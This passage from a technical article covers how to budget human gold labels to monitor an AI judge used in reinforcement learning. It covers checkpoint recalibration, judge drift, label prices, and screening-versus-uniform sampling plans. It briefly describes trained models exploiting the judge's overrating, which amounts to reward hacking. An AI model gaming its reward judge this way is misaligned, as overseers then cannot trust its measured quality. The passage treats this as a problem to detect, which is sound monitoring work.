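Kim also considers grading different kinds of response at different rates. In one example, ρ² is 0.8 for half the responses and 0.3 for the other half, so people should grade nearly twice as many of the second kind. That takes 94 labels, compared with about 101 at a uniform rate. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, so uneven sampling is best left until the judge's accuracy on each kind of prompt is well known.

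### Why each checkpoint needs fresh labels

A team could save many more gold labels if it could measure the judge's error once and reuse the correction for the whole run. That is safe only if the judge's errors stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that the PPI correction requires the difference between the true label and the judge's label to have the same distribution in the graded and ungraded sets. Training against a judge tends to violate this condition because it rewards whatever the judge overrates.

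In the earlier example, the judge overrated responses by 0.9. Suppose that 400 steps later its mean score has risen to 8.8. With the old correction, quality appears to have risen from 6.5 to 7.9. But in a freshly labeled sample of the new responses, people give a mean score of 6.6 and the judge gives 8.9. The correction is now 2.3, so quality is still 6.5.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how well a judge's calibration transfers, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 provided the gold scores. They calibrated the judge on one Llama model's answers, and the calibration also held for a rerun of that model, a larger Llama model and a changed system prompt. It failed for a model told to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same in every case, so only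 the style of the answers had changed.

None of the three successful transfers involved a model trained against the judge, so they offer little reassurance about reinforcement learning. The failure is an extreme case, since nobody trains a model to be unhelpful. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues provide better evidence. In those runs, a growing share of the training judge's new credits was false.

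Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh gold labels for each new model, to test whether the judge's average error is still zero. A feature monitor also has to use the fresh labels to correct the judge's slope on the feature. A judge that overrates long answers by half a point and underrates short ones by the same amount has no average error, but its slope on length is wrong.

The judge also tends to become less useful as the model exploits it. Akter and colleagues measured a fall in correlation that, with nine ungraded responses for every graded one, would have made each human label as informative as 2.7 labels without the judge at the first checkpoint and 1.5 at the last. A judge that isn't part of the reward should lose less of its usefulness.

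A hosted judge can also change when its provider updates it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled responses. Because the set is fixed, a shift in its scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real version change, this check identified the judge as the cause in all 60 simulated runs.

### What a label costs

Published prices for human labels vary nearly two-hundredfold, mainly with the difficulty of the task and the expertise it requires.

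| Source | Task | Price per human label |
|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Marking hate speech in a short TikTok comment | $0.083 |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Deciding whether "they" means one person or several | $0.93 |
| *JudgmentBench* | A lawyer's judgement of legal work | About $16 |

All three papers date from 2026. The middle figure counts only usable labels. The researchers paid crowdworkers $0.41 per example but discarded more than half of the responses. The last figure is the estimated value of the lawyers' time, $48,500, divided by 3,069 judgements. None of these tasks involved grading chat answers. Checking a few hundred words for accuracy takes more work than reading one pronoun, so the middle price is probably a lower bound for careful grading. The lawyers' rate is a reasonable guide for specialist topics.

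Judge calls cost far less than human labels. Li prices a call to a strong judge, with about 600 input tokens, at $0.00156, and a call to a cheap judge at $0.0002. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 judgements for three language models, with each judgement checking one response against one criterion. At Li's price for the strong judge, one crowdworker label costs the same as 600 judge calls, and one lawyer's judgement the same as 10,000. A team can therefore have the judge score as many responses as the formula can use, and plan its budget around the human labels.

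### Spending 2,000 labels over 20 checkpoints

Suppose a team can afford 2,000 human labels for a run with 20 checkpoints. It wants to know whether longer answers are still better, and it will act if the within-prompt correlation between length and gold score falls below 0.30. At each checkpoint, the model answers 200 held-out prompts five times each, and an AI judge that isn't used in the reward scores all 1,000 responses. The judge is just accurate enough to make each human label as informative as 1.5 labels would be without it. Both plans below limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5% if the true correlation never falls below 0.30.

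*Equal spread.* People grade all five responses to 20 randomly chosen prompts at every checkpoint, for a total of 100 labels per checkpoint. After subtracting the prompt means and counting the judge's scores as a 1.5-fold increase in effective sample size, Fisher's z has a standard error of 1/√(1.5 × 78), or 0.092. Each of the 20 tests checks only for a fall in the correlation and has a false alarm rate of 0.25%. The alarm goes off when the estimated correlation is below 0.05.

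*Screening and audit.* People grade only 50 responses per checkpoint, from ten prompts, which leaves 1,000 labels in reserve. An estimate below 0.09 triggers an audit. For the audit, the judge scores 5,000 new responses from the same checkpoint, and people grade 500 of them, five for each of 100 prompts. The alarm goes off if the audit's estimate is below 0.23. The reserve is enough for two audits. Because an audit doesn't use the screening labels that triggered it, each has a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

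The table shows what happens if the true correlation drops suddenly and stays down. The wait includes the checkpoint at which the alarm goes off.

| Correlation after the drop | Equal spread: chance of alarm at each checkpoint | Equal spread: average wait | Screening and audit: chance of alarm at each checkpoint | Screening and audit: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 71% | 1.4 checkpoints | 76% | 1.3 checkpoints |
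| 0.10 | 29% | 3.4 checkpoints | 47% | 2.1 checkpoints |
| 0.20 | 5% | 20 checkpoints | 15% | 6.7 checkpoints |

The plans are about equally good at detecting a complete loss of the correlation. Screening is better at detecting smaller falls because its first test can be more lenient. A false alarm from the screen wastes 500 labels, whereas one under the equal spread might stop the run. With 80% power, one checkpoint of the equal spread can detect a fall from 0.30 to −0.03, and an audit can detect a fall from 0.30 to 0.19.

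The comparison is slightly unfair to the equal spread, because testing each checkpoint separately ignores the evidence from earlier ones. A CUSUM chart with h = 4 on the same labels would cut its waits to roughly 2, 3 and 7 checkpoints, with a false alarm rate of about 6% per run. That removes most of screening's advantage for small falls. Li found something similar with a strong AI judge as the gold standard. Sampling more heavily as evidence of a problem accumulated used fewer gold labels than sampling at a fixed rate, but it detected changes more slowly, except for the faintest ones, where the two methods tied.

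The remaining benefit of screening is that it saves labels on healthy runs. If the true correlation stays near 0.50, it almost never triggers an audit, and the run uses 1,000 labels instead of 2,000.

| | Human labels | At $0.93 each | At $16 each | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | 2,000 | $1,860 | $32,000 | $31 |
| Screening, no audit | 1,000 | $930 | $16,000 | $31 |
| Screening, one audit | 1,500 | $1,395 | $24,000 | $39 |
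| Screening, two audits | 2,000 | $1,860 | $32,000 | $47 |

Audits also take time. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, people needed one to two hours to label 100 examples, so 500 labels would take five to ten hours even on that simple task. The team has to pause training or accept that the model will keep learning from the faulty reward while people grade. The reserve can also run out. If the true correlation is exactly 0.30, there is about a one in four chance that at least two screens will fail by luck and use up both audits.

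Both plans depend on the judge. If its scores stop tracking gold, the chance of detecting a drop to zero at any one checkpoint falls from 71% to 47% under the equal spread and from 76% to 60% under screening. Watching five features instead of one, with the same overall limits on false alarms and audits, lowers that chance to about half under either plan, even when the judge's scores still track gold.

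The same labels can track the mean gold score, though the choice of prompts matters more here than the choice of plan. With an ICC of 0.3 and without the judge, 100 labels per checkpoint can detect a fall of 0.59 standard deviations between two checkpoints if the prompts change. If people grade responses to the same 20 prompts each time, the labels can detect a fall of 0.33 standard deviations.
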